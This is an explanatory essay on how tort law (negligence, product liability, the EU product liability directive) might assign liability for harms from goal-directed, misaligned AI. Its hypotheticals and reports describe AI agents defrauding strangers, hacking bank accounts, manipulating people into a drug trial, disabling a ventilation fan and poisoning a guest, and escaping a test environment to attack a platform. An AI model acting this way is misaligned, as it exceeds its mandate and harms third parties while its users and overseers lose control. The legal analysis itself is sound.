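# Defective product, dangerous animal or wayward employee: legal analogies for harms from goal-directed AI

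## What the law asks when someone is harmed

The law is unsettled on who must pay when an AI system injures somebody by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Few statutes deal with the question directly, so lawyers reason from older cases. They have compared such a system to a defective product, a dangerous animal, an employee who strayed from assigned work and a person in someone else's custody. Some have also compared it to the slaves and forfeited objects of older law. Each comparison brings its own rule on who pays and what the injured person has to prove.

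Most of these rules are part of tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case and legislatures have increasingly amended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

One aim of tort law is compensation. Somebody who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbor's property may owe the neighbor $3,000. Another aim is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to spend money preventing them. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the price of an OpenAI product leaves out the danger to bystanders, and that the threat of a lawsuit makes the company take that danger into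 account. Both aims fail when the harm is large enough, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Weil estimates that the largest current insurance policies cover around $10 billion.

### Negligence

The broadest tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

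Suppose a courier is riding downhill when the brake cable snaps, and the bicycle hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The courier firm owns the bicycle and has not checked its brakes for two years. To win a negligence claim against the firm, the pedestrian must prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage.

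Duty is easy to establish for physical harm. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone owes reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower where the harm is only lost money or distress. This is a problem for AI agents because so much of their work is with accounts and data. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is told to keep its user's online business profitable and defrauds a stranger to do so. Even if the developer was careless in releasing the agent, the stranger has no negligence claim against the developer under present doctrine, because the loss is purely financial.

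Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and two years without a brake check looks like a clear breach. Courts give a lot of weight to whether the defendant broke a safety statute or ignored the standards of its industry. The broken leg is the damage.

Causation has two requirements. The first is that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. If the cable had a hidden flaw that no inspection would have caught, the missed inspections made no difference and the claim fails. The second is that the link between breach and injury is direct enough for a court to hold the firm liable, which usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

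### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had readjusted her mooring lines. A tanker's propeller holed her and she sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Was it careless of the owner to leave her empty? Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), answered that it depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

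B < P × L.

The harbor was crowded, the January days were short and wartime traffic was heavy, so Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The courier firm's case shows the arithmetic. Say a yearly brake inspection costs $200 per bicycle. Without it there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a cable fails and someone suffers a $50,000 injury. Then P × L is $500, which is more than $200, and skipping the inspection is negligent. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, P × L falls to $50 and the firm may skip it. (If the inspection catches only some of the bad cables, the sensible comparison is with the part of the expected loss that it would prevent. An inspection that prevents a third of the $500 is not worth $200.)

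Hand put no figures into his own formula, and courts rarely have good ones. With AI, it is also hard to decide what counts as a precaution. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car crash courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a smaller car would have done. The corresponding questions for an AI developer are whether it ran the usual tests and safety training. If it did, and no known technique would have stopped the harmful behavior, the only precaution left is not to release the system, which is the precaution a court is least likely to consider.

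The P in the formula is the probability as it looked beforehand, so it depends on foreseeability. An injury is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this general kind. The barge's owner had to foresee only that somebody in that busy harbor might do the work carelessly, not that these two men would botch these particular lines. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reasons similarly that the individual outputs of existing AI systems are often unpredictable, but the type of output is generally foreseeable.

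A developer who truthfully testifies that nobody predicted the event has not shown that it was unforeseeable. The outcome may depend on how the court describes what happened. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that an agent would break into a particular bank through a particular flaw, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent told to make money might break the law to do it. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability nebulous and pliable, and note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay for it.

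### Liability without fault

The courier firm that neglected its brakes pays for its own fault. Two other grounds of liability do not require the person who pays to be at fault.

Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. It applies to certain things and activities, including defective products. If the snapped cable was defective when a commercial seller sold it, the pedestrian can claim against that seller without proving that anyone was careless. One reason for this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business is often better able than the injured person to bear the loss or insure against it.

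Now suppose the pedestrian breaks her leg when a leopard escapes from a private collection and knocks her down. The keeper must pay despite having had a double fence, good locks and a night guard. According to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, when American courts made negligence the general basis of tort law in the nineteenth century, they left strict liability in place for wild animals kept as pets.

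In a third version, a delivery driver negligently glances at his phone and his van hits her. The employer is liable even though it chose the driver carefully, trained him well and maintained the van, because he was driving for work. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer. Unlike the leopard rule, it applies only if the employee did something wrong. If the driver was careful and the pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus, the employer is not vicariously liable. Vicarious liability also ordinarily covers only the range of an employee's conduct known as the scope of employment.

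One event can support several claims. If the driver had a record of crashes and the employer never checked, the pedestrian can also sue the employer for its own fault. Lawyers call this negligent hiring. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies the idea to people who pick an unsuitable AI agent for a task.

### Botched tasks and unwanted goals

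A goal-directed AI system plans and takes a series of actions toward an outcome, rather than giving a single answer. For example, a program that names the cheapest flight only gives an answer, while one that searches for flights, compares them, enters the card details and rebooks after a cancellation is goal-directed. Saying that a system has a goal means that it selects actions by whether they lead to some result, and does not imply that the system is conscious.

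Misalignment is an AI system competently pursuing a goal, or using means, that its developer and user did not want. Competence separates it from ordinary failure. Herbosch gives an example of each, though he lists both under errors. The ordinary failure is an image-recognition system that no longer recognizes a picture after someone alters a few pixels, too slightly for a human eye to notice. The misaligned system is a robot vacuum that ejects dust solely to collect it again. It collects dust very well, but its owner wanted a clean floor.

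A rough test for telling the two apart is whether more skill would have helped. A better image system would read the altered picture correctly, but a better vacuum of the same design would only repeat its eject-and-collect cycle faster. More training data may prevent the misreading, whereas the vacuum needs a different measure of success or someone watching it. Real cases can be hard to sort because an agent that deletes a customer's files may have misunderstood the request or may have found that deletion was the quickest way to finish.

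The unwanted means that more capable systems use can be crimes. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a user who tells a model to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. If the user had asked for the hacking, that would be misuse rather than misalignment, and the user would be the obvious person to sue. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

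### Possible defendants

Otherwise the injured person has up to three potential defendants. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One company may be all three, as when a developer runs its own model on its own projects. The chain is often longer. On AXRP, Weil says that if one company builds a large model, a second adapts it for some task and a third sells the result, the victim could sue all of them. In most states the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares. In the remaining states each defendant pays only its own share.

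Nobody can sue the AI system itself, because it is not a legal person, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages. Herbosch writes that current law treats AI systems as tools. Some scholars would give them a limited legal personality, but he replies that somebody would then have to define their legal capacity, set up an estate for them and find humans to represent them. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws denying AI legal personhood. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) criticizes these laws as premature.

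Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded him $812.02, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts. That document analyzes a California bill to rule out such defenses in advance, which the governor signed in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the enacted text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that it caused the harm autonomously, but they may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This leaves them a fair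 amount of room when a misaligned system causes harm, because they may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

### What makes a legal analogy good

A legal analogy is an argument for applying a rule from a settled case to a new one. It succeeds when the reasons for the rule are also present in the new case, whether or not the two cases look alike. Strict liability applies to both a leopard and a shed full of explosives because each is an unusual and serious danger that careful handling does not remove. A stuffed leopard looks like a live one but poses no such danger. Weil argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category as tigers and dynamite, and the argument depends on whether AI poses that kind of danger.

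A court has to know what a rule is for before extending it to AI. If sellers are liable for defective products because a business can spread the loss, the rule suits a company that sells millions of customers access to a model, but not a student who posts a model online for free, even if the two models are identical. When an analogy holds only in part, the court has to decide whether to adopt the whole rule, narrow it or reject it.

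Scholars who apply this test disagree on the result. Herbosch finds that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that existing tort law needs only targeted refinements. Ramakrishnan thinks the special rules for products, dangerous activities and employees rest on assumptions that do not hold for general-purpose models. He would build mainly on negligence, which requires far fewer assumptions about the thing that caused the harm.

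Misaligned AI is hard to classify partly because it fits several descriptions at once. A company designs it, tests it and puts it on the market, as it would a product. But the company cannot fully predict what the AI will do, just as an owner cannot fully predict an animal. The AI also takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out on its own, as an employee does.

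## When an AI system counts as a product

Product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries that their defective goods cause. It developed in the United States partly because injured customers had trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle had burst in a California waitress's hand. She could describe the explosion but did not know what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. She won on negligence. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the company should have been liable even without negligence, partly because an injured customer usually knows less about the manufacturing process than the manufacturer does. Courts took up his idea in the 1960s.

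The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US common law called Restatements. They are not law, but courts often follow them. The 1998 Restatement on product liability covers anyone in the business of selling or distributing products. The factory, the wholesaler and the shop can all be liable for the same defective heater, but a man who sells his old heater to a neighbor is not. The injured person need not have bought anything. In 1969 California's highest court allowed bystanders to claim, and in 1976 Florida's did too.

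### The steps of a claim

Suppose a company sells a monthly subscription to an AI agent that runs a household's heating. The owner tells it to cut the gas bill. The agent works out that the ventilation fan lets warm air escape, so it turns the fan off. Carbon monoxide from the boiler builds up overnight and puts a visiting friend in the hospital. To win a product liability claim, the friend must show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the poisoning, and that the law covers this kind of damage.

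Poisoning easily meets the damage requirement because it is a bodily injury. The requirement would be harder to meet if the agent had cut the bill by tricking a neighbor into paying it, since the Restatement's rule covers harm to persons or property and the neighbor would have lost only money. Ramakrishnan still thinks product liability might do more than negligence for a consumer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent, because such behavior violates what consumers may legitimately expect. A court that agreed would have to extend the Restatement's rule to purely financial loss.

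The friend should also be able to prove causation. The agent's log will record when it turned off the fan, and a heating engineer can explain how that led to the harm. Proving that the agent did harm isn't enough to prove a defect, and American law has separate tests for a flaw in one unit and a flaw in the whole design. But those tests apply to the friend's claim only if the agent is a product.

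### Why software fits badly

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count when their distribution and use are similar enough. Software is intangible, and a customer who uses it over the internet never takes possession of a copy. Online access therefore looks more like a service, and ordinary negligence law governs most services.

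Much software also delivers words and pictures, which courts generally refuse to treat as products. They have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab a boy. Courts usually separate the container from its contents. A cookbook whose binding cuts a reader's hand is a defective product, but product liability ordinarily does not apply if a recipe calls for a poisonous mushroom.

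Apps fall between the two, and judges have disagreed about them. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over certain design features of social media platforms. That same year, a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

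The first major American ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in a case about Character.AI, which lets users talk with AI versions of real and fictional people. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product.

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims at an early stage of the case, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia had complained about both what the characters told her son and how the company had built the app. She alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters to use human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in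 the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and helped to integrate it.

Ramakrishnan describes the ruling as holding that such chatbots are products, but Conway's wording is narrower. The limit would not hinder a claim over the poisoned friend, because turning off a fan expresses no idea. It could matter a lot when an agent does harm by talking, for example by manipulating people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The developer would say that the victims are complaining about words, and the victims would have to answer, as Garcia did, that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the system's design.

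In January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective, the defendants agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

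A government can also sue over a chatbot without settling whether the chatbot is a product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing ChatGPT carelessly and misleading the public about its safety. It alleges that the chatbot aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. The state relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and it asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. The complaint repeatedly calls ChatGPT a product but says in one place that chatbots provide "an online service". This inconsistency does little harm to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told its customers and would apply about as well to a service.

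### The European Union's directive

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question American judges are deciding case by case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer runs it on a phone or uses it through the cloud. Liability does not depend on fault. The directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

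Under the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public may rightly expect. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm that behavior causes. The preamble guides judges but does not create a rule of its own. Still, this passage comes close to describing misalignment, and it would help the poisoned friend answer a company that says it did not expect the behavior.

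The Directive also deals with Traynor's problem of proof. Once the friend has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court presumes that the agent was defective if the company fails to comply, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The company may rebut this presumption.

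The rule on obvious malfunctions may not help much with misaligned AI. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes, whereas the heating agent lowered the gas bill, as its owner had asked. The friend would do better with another presumption, which covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under it, the friend need only show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works inside.

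Suppose the agent was harmless when the owner subscribed but learned three months later to turn off the fan. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The Directive removes that defense when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send updates has that control.

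Another defense is a greater threat to the friend's claim. A company is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. (Member states may remove this defense under certain conditions.) The company might prove that no existing test would have exposed this agent's tendency to turn off fans. The friend would reply that researchers had known for years that AI systems find harmful shortcuts. The outcome would largely depend on how narrowly the court describes what went wrong, as it does with foreseeability in negligence. But a company that keeps updating its agent still has control of it, so what researchers learn after the release also counts.

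The Directive does not cover many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, so a company cannot use it to claim for servers that an agent wrecks. Individuals can claim for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they did not use professionally. They cannot claim for money that an agent swindles out of them.

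The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presuming that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The swindled person must therefore rely on national law.

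### Harm without a sale

Even if an AI model counts as a product, American product liability law applies only when somebody sells or distributes it. Ramakrishnan's main criticism of product liability starts from this limit.

Suppose the company never sells its heating agent and uses it only to run its own offices. The agent turns off the same kind of fan for the same reason, and a visitor is poisoned. The software and the injury are the same, but because there was no sale, the visitor has to prove negligence. This leaves a gap for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model. Ramakrishnan writes that many people inside and outside the industry expect some of the most significant risks of AI to come from internal deployment.

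The same gap appears when a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release to the public and lends a copy to an outside tester. If one of the tester's employees steals the copy and uses it to hurt people, the victims cannot use product liability against the developer. The same is true if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run the model) from the developer's own servers. Ramakrishnan argues that in both cases the developer can be held liable for negligence if it was careless about security.

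It is less clear whether product liability covers open release. If a developer posts its weights online for anyone to download and does so for commercial advantage, a court could treat the release as commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply without such a motive. Courts could extend it to these releases, but then everyone in the chain of distribution would be liable. A hobbyist who built the free model into a free app would be liable for the model's defects alongside the developer, despite having little power to fix them.

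### Harm from what the company did

Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability makes juries look at the finished product when the problem may be the company's conduct. Jurors hearing a design claim in California may have to weigh the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative design. But developers don't design a model's weights as an engineer designs a brake, because training finds them by trial and error. If a developer skipped its safety tests and released a model with a dangerous tendency, it is unclear what alternative design the jury should consider. It makes more sense to ask how much testing the developer should have done, which is a question of negligence.

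The mismatch is worse when people are part of the safety system. If software flags an agent's suspicious behavior and an employee ignores the alert, the agent itself might still be as safe as anyone could have made it. Or if a developer uses a separate AI model to monitor everything its other models do, and the monitor misses an attack, the failure might count as a product defect only if the monitor is technically part of the system that customers bought. Ramakrishnan finds it undesirable for liability to depend on such details.

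In many states, an injured person can add a negligence claim to a design-defect claim. Ramakrishnan worries that the design question will still dominate, since the same jury hears both claims on the same evidence. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find both that a Chevrolet Blazer's design had no defect and that the company had designed it negligently.

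His last objection is that product law developed to protect consumers, while AI systems can hurt anyone. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a manufacturer of the fertilizer that they said was used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim in 1998 because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect, even though the victims were not farmers. A misaligned agent may raise a similar problem by serving its user at a stranger's expense. For example, an agent that secretly cheats suppliers to save its user money may still meet the user's expectations.

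### The case for product liability

Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan calls probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, answers the objection about conduct by arguing that a developer's choices about training data and testing can serve as evidence in a product claim. If the company never tried the heating agent in a house with a gas boiler, for example, that helps to show that the agent it sold was unsafe. Her argument works poorly for the employee who ignored an alert, unless the court treats the company's human reviewers as part of the product. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer's choices can be evidence but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort their significance.

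The law professor David Vladeck went further in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which is mainly about driverless cars. He proposed that the manufacturer should pay for a crash when investigators can find neither a defect nor a human at fault, because the victim has done nothing wrong and the manufacturer can spread the cost through its prices. Both sides would also avoid the expense of litigating over a cause nobody can find. Vladeck thought a predictable rule might even be better for innovation than an uncertain search for fault.

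His argument is clearly strong for misaligned AI, because experts may never work out why a model adopted a particular goal. It also shows how odd it is to make strict liability depend on a sale. A developer running its own unreleased model controls the model's safety at least as completely as a seller would, and can buy insurance just as easily. If those are good reasons for holding the seller strictly liable, they apply to the developer too.

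Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for some egregious behavior, but he thinks changing negligence law would achieve most of the benefit. When a model clearly malfunctions, or does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behavior alone. The visitor poisoned at the company's offices could then reach a jury without first finding out what happened during training. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, whereas under Vladeck's approach the manufacturer would have to pay regardless.

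### Which gaps legislation could close

Product status is the easiest gap to close, because a legislature can declare that AI systems are products. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would do this nationally. It was still in the Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

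The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that can take actions toward "human- or machine-defined objectives", according to sponsors Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That appears broad enough to cover a system pursuing a goal that no person chose. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law if the victim sued afterward. The National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness.

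Declaring that AI systems are products does not turn a developer's internal use into a sale. To cover internal use, a legislature would have to base liability on something other than a sale, and the European directive may already have done so. It covers products that a company puts into service, which includes the first commercial use in the EU of something never previously marketed there. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Together, these provisions seem to cover a developer that runs an unreleased model for its own business in Paris, though probably not one that runs it only in San Francisco. No court has tested this reading. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts or legislatures will extend product liability beyond sale and distribution, but if this reading is right, Europe has at least partly done so.

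The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, but also the original developer of a powerful model if the developer had no commercial purpose. A company that builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. A legislature could instead keep the original developer liable and exempt only people who adapt the model without charge.

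Stolen weights, skipped tests and ignored alerts are harder to fit into any definition of a product, because the fault lies in how the company behaved. A statutory duty of care would address that behavior more directly. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that Senate negotiators were debating one in September 2026 that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Congress could also attach liability to a particular kind of harm. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Such a rule could cover a model that had never left its developer's computers, as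 long as Congress did not make liability depend on a sale.

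## Manufacturing and design defects, and random and systematic AI failures

Even if a court accepts that the heating agent is a product, the poisoned friend must still prove that it was defective. The 1998 Restatement divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. The friend's claim depends mostly on the first two.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from the product's intended design. Under section 2 of the Restatement, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the seller is liable for such a defect "even though all possible care was exercised". For example, a bottler is liable if a cracked bottle leaves the plant and bursts, however carefully it inspected its bottles.

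A design defect is a flaw in the design, so every unit has it. If the bottler specified glass too thin for the pressure, every bottle is dangerous even when made as planned. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

The difference between a manufacturing defect and a design defect can decide a case. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a nearly new Ford truck in Austin. He said he lost control because the rear axle had come loose, while Ford said the crash had knocked it loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from Ford's "specifications or planned output". Without that instruction, jurors might have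 been faulting the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

### Two tests for a design

Most courts judge a design at least partly by the risk-utility test, which compares the design's dangers with its benefits and with the cost of making it safer. The test works much like the Hand formula, except that jurors apply it to the product instead of the company's conduct. For example, in a Nevada case from CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a man died when his Ford Excursion rolled over. The plaintiff offered evidence that Ford could have reinforced the roof for $70 per vehicle, adding 70 pounds. Ford disputed that this was feasible.

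Ford also asked the judge to instruct the jury on risk-utility, because Nevada used the older consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted that test in favor of risk-utility. However, according to the casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts now use risk-utility analysis to work out what consumers may fairly expect, and Pennsylvania's highest court has declined to adopt the 1998 Restatement's rules.

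States also differ on who has to prove what. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once victims show that the design was a substantial factor in their injury, the seller must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under model instructions from New Jersey Courts, the seller has a defense that ends the case if no alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's intended function. A company could argue that requiring an AI agent to get permission for every action would make it safe but substantially impair its function.

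### Inferring a defect from the way a product failed

Sometimes a product fails so strangely that a defect is the obvious explanation, though nobody can find it. Under the malfunction doctrine, set out in Section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. The doctrine grew out of an 1863 English negligence case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby, who had no way of finding out why. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let jurors infer a developer's carelessness from its model's behavior borrows from this doctrine.

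A federal appeals court read the malfunction doctrine narrowly in August 2026. Millentine Coates had been driving a 14-year-old Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, she said, the airbags went off for no reason and she hit a hillside. The airbag computer had recorded neither the crash nor the airbags deploying. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge Porter (2026) held that she could not use the doctrine because the car and the computer were still available to inspect. Coates argued that the missing data was as bad as a destroyed product. Porter rejected this, partly because her own expert had recommended taking the computer apart and nobody had done it. He acknowledged that other courts disagree on whether a victim can use the doctrine when the product survives.

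This reasoning could hurt the poisoned friend's case, because an AI model usually survives the accident intact, with its weights still on the developer's servers. But those weights are billions of numbers, and an engineer who examines them may never learn why the agent turned off the fan, whereas one who opens an airbag computer may find a burnt circuit. The friend could argue that a product nobody can interpret is not really available for inspection. Coates made a similar argument and lost, but the friend would have a better chance after trying every test an expert suggested.

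It is easier for the friend than for Coates to show that the flaw existed when the product left the manufacturer. Coates's car had been through three owners, several repairs and at least one earlier collision, so the flaw might have developed after Ford sold it. A model's weights do not wear out, so if the copy that ran the house matches the one the company released, its tendencies were there from the start.

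A published warning may cause plaintiffs more trouble. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) describes a patient who suffered a second-degree burn from a medical device and relied on the malfunction doctrine. The label had listed burns as a risk. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) reports that the Idaho Supreme Court rejected her argument because a known risk can injure someone without a manufacturing defect. An AI developer that warns of unsafe shortcuts could make the same argument about the fan.

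### The intended design of a trained model

Ford's drawings make it easy to tell whether a truck bolt departs from its intended design. An article from IADC (2019), an association of defense lawyers, traces the defect categories to mass production, in which factories made uniform goods from one design or a few. For a trained model, a court could treat the weights, the training process or the developer's published specification as the intended design.

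If the weights are the design, misalignment is never a manufacturing defect. Every copy has the same weights, so a copy departs from the design only if a file becomes corrupted or a server loads the wrong version. Ramakrishnan comes close to this view. He thinks a model that encourages suicide probably does not have a manufacturing defect, because courts generally reserve that term for flaws in a particular item, not in a whole product line.

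Looking at the training process leads to a different answer. Suppose the company plans to reward its agent for low gas bills and penalize it heavily for unsafe air, but a programmer's typing error turns the penalty into a reward. Every copy of the finished agent will favor unsafe air, contrary to the company's plan. This is like a contaminated batch of medicine, and strict liability seems appropriate. But if the programmers carried out the plan perfectly and the agent still learned to turn off fans, the plan itself was bad, and nothing departed from it.

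If a published specification counted as the intended design, far more AI failures would be manufacturing defects. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and nearly all misaligned behavior, such as poisoning guests, departs from them. The Texas phrase "planned output" seems to support this reading, since nobody planned for the fan to stop.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor and the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, explains the difficulty in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. But developers state AI safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended, however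 careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A company could also reduce this liability by promising less, which the law should not encourage.

To fix this, he proposes judging defects by consumer expectations again. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be risk-free, so an accident alone would not prove a defect. This approach works better for the subscriber than for the friend, who never saw a warning and may not have known that software was running the fan.

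The training process is probably the most sensible choice. Strict liability would then apply to mistakes in carrying out a plan, and the design tests would apply to the plan. The drawback for victims is that most misalignment would be a design question, even when the developer did not expect it.

### One failure in 10,000 runs

The same model can also behave differently when given the same request twice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. Gabison and Xian list this instability among the weaknesses of agents built on such models. The heating agent might leave the fan on in 9,999 runs and turn it off in one.

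An AI model that causes harm at random in a small fraction of its runs is like a car whose electronics, working exactly as designed, set off the airbag at random on one trip in 10,000. The flaw is in every car, just as the harmful run used the same weights as the harmless ones. A bottling plant that produces one cracked bottle in 10,000 is a weaker comparison, because the cracked bottle differs from the others. The bottler is liable regardless of care because the random failure happens in the factory. The airbag failure happens on the road, so the carmaker may get to argue about alternative designs, though the injured people would probably not see much difference between the two cases.

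A systematic failure can produce the same accident rate as a random one. For example, the agent might always turn off the fan in houses with a certain old boiler, which one house in 10,000 has. Engineers can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by repeating the request many times under the same conditions. The distinction matters because a systematic failure may have a simple fix, such as a rule for that boiler, while a random one may require checks on every run.

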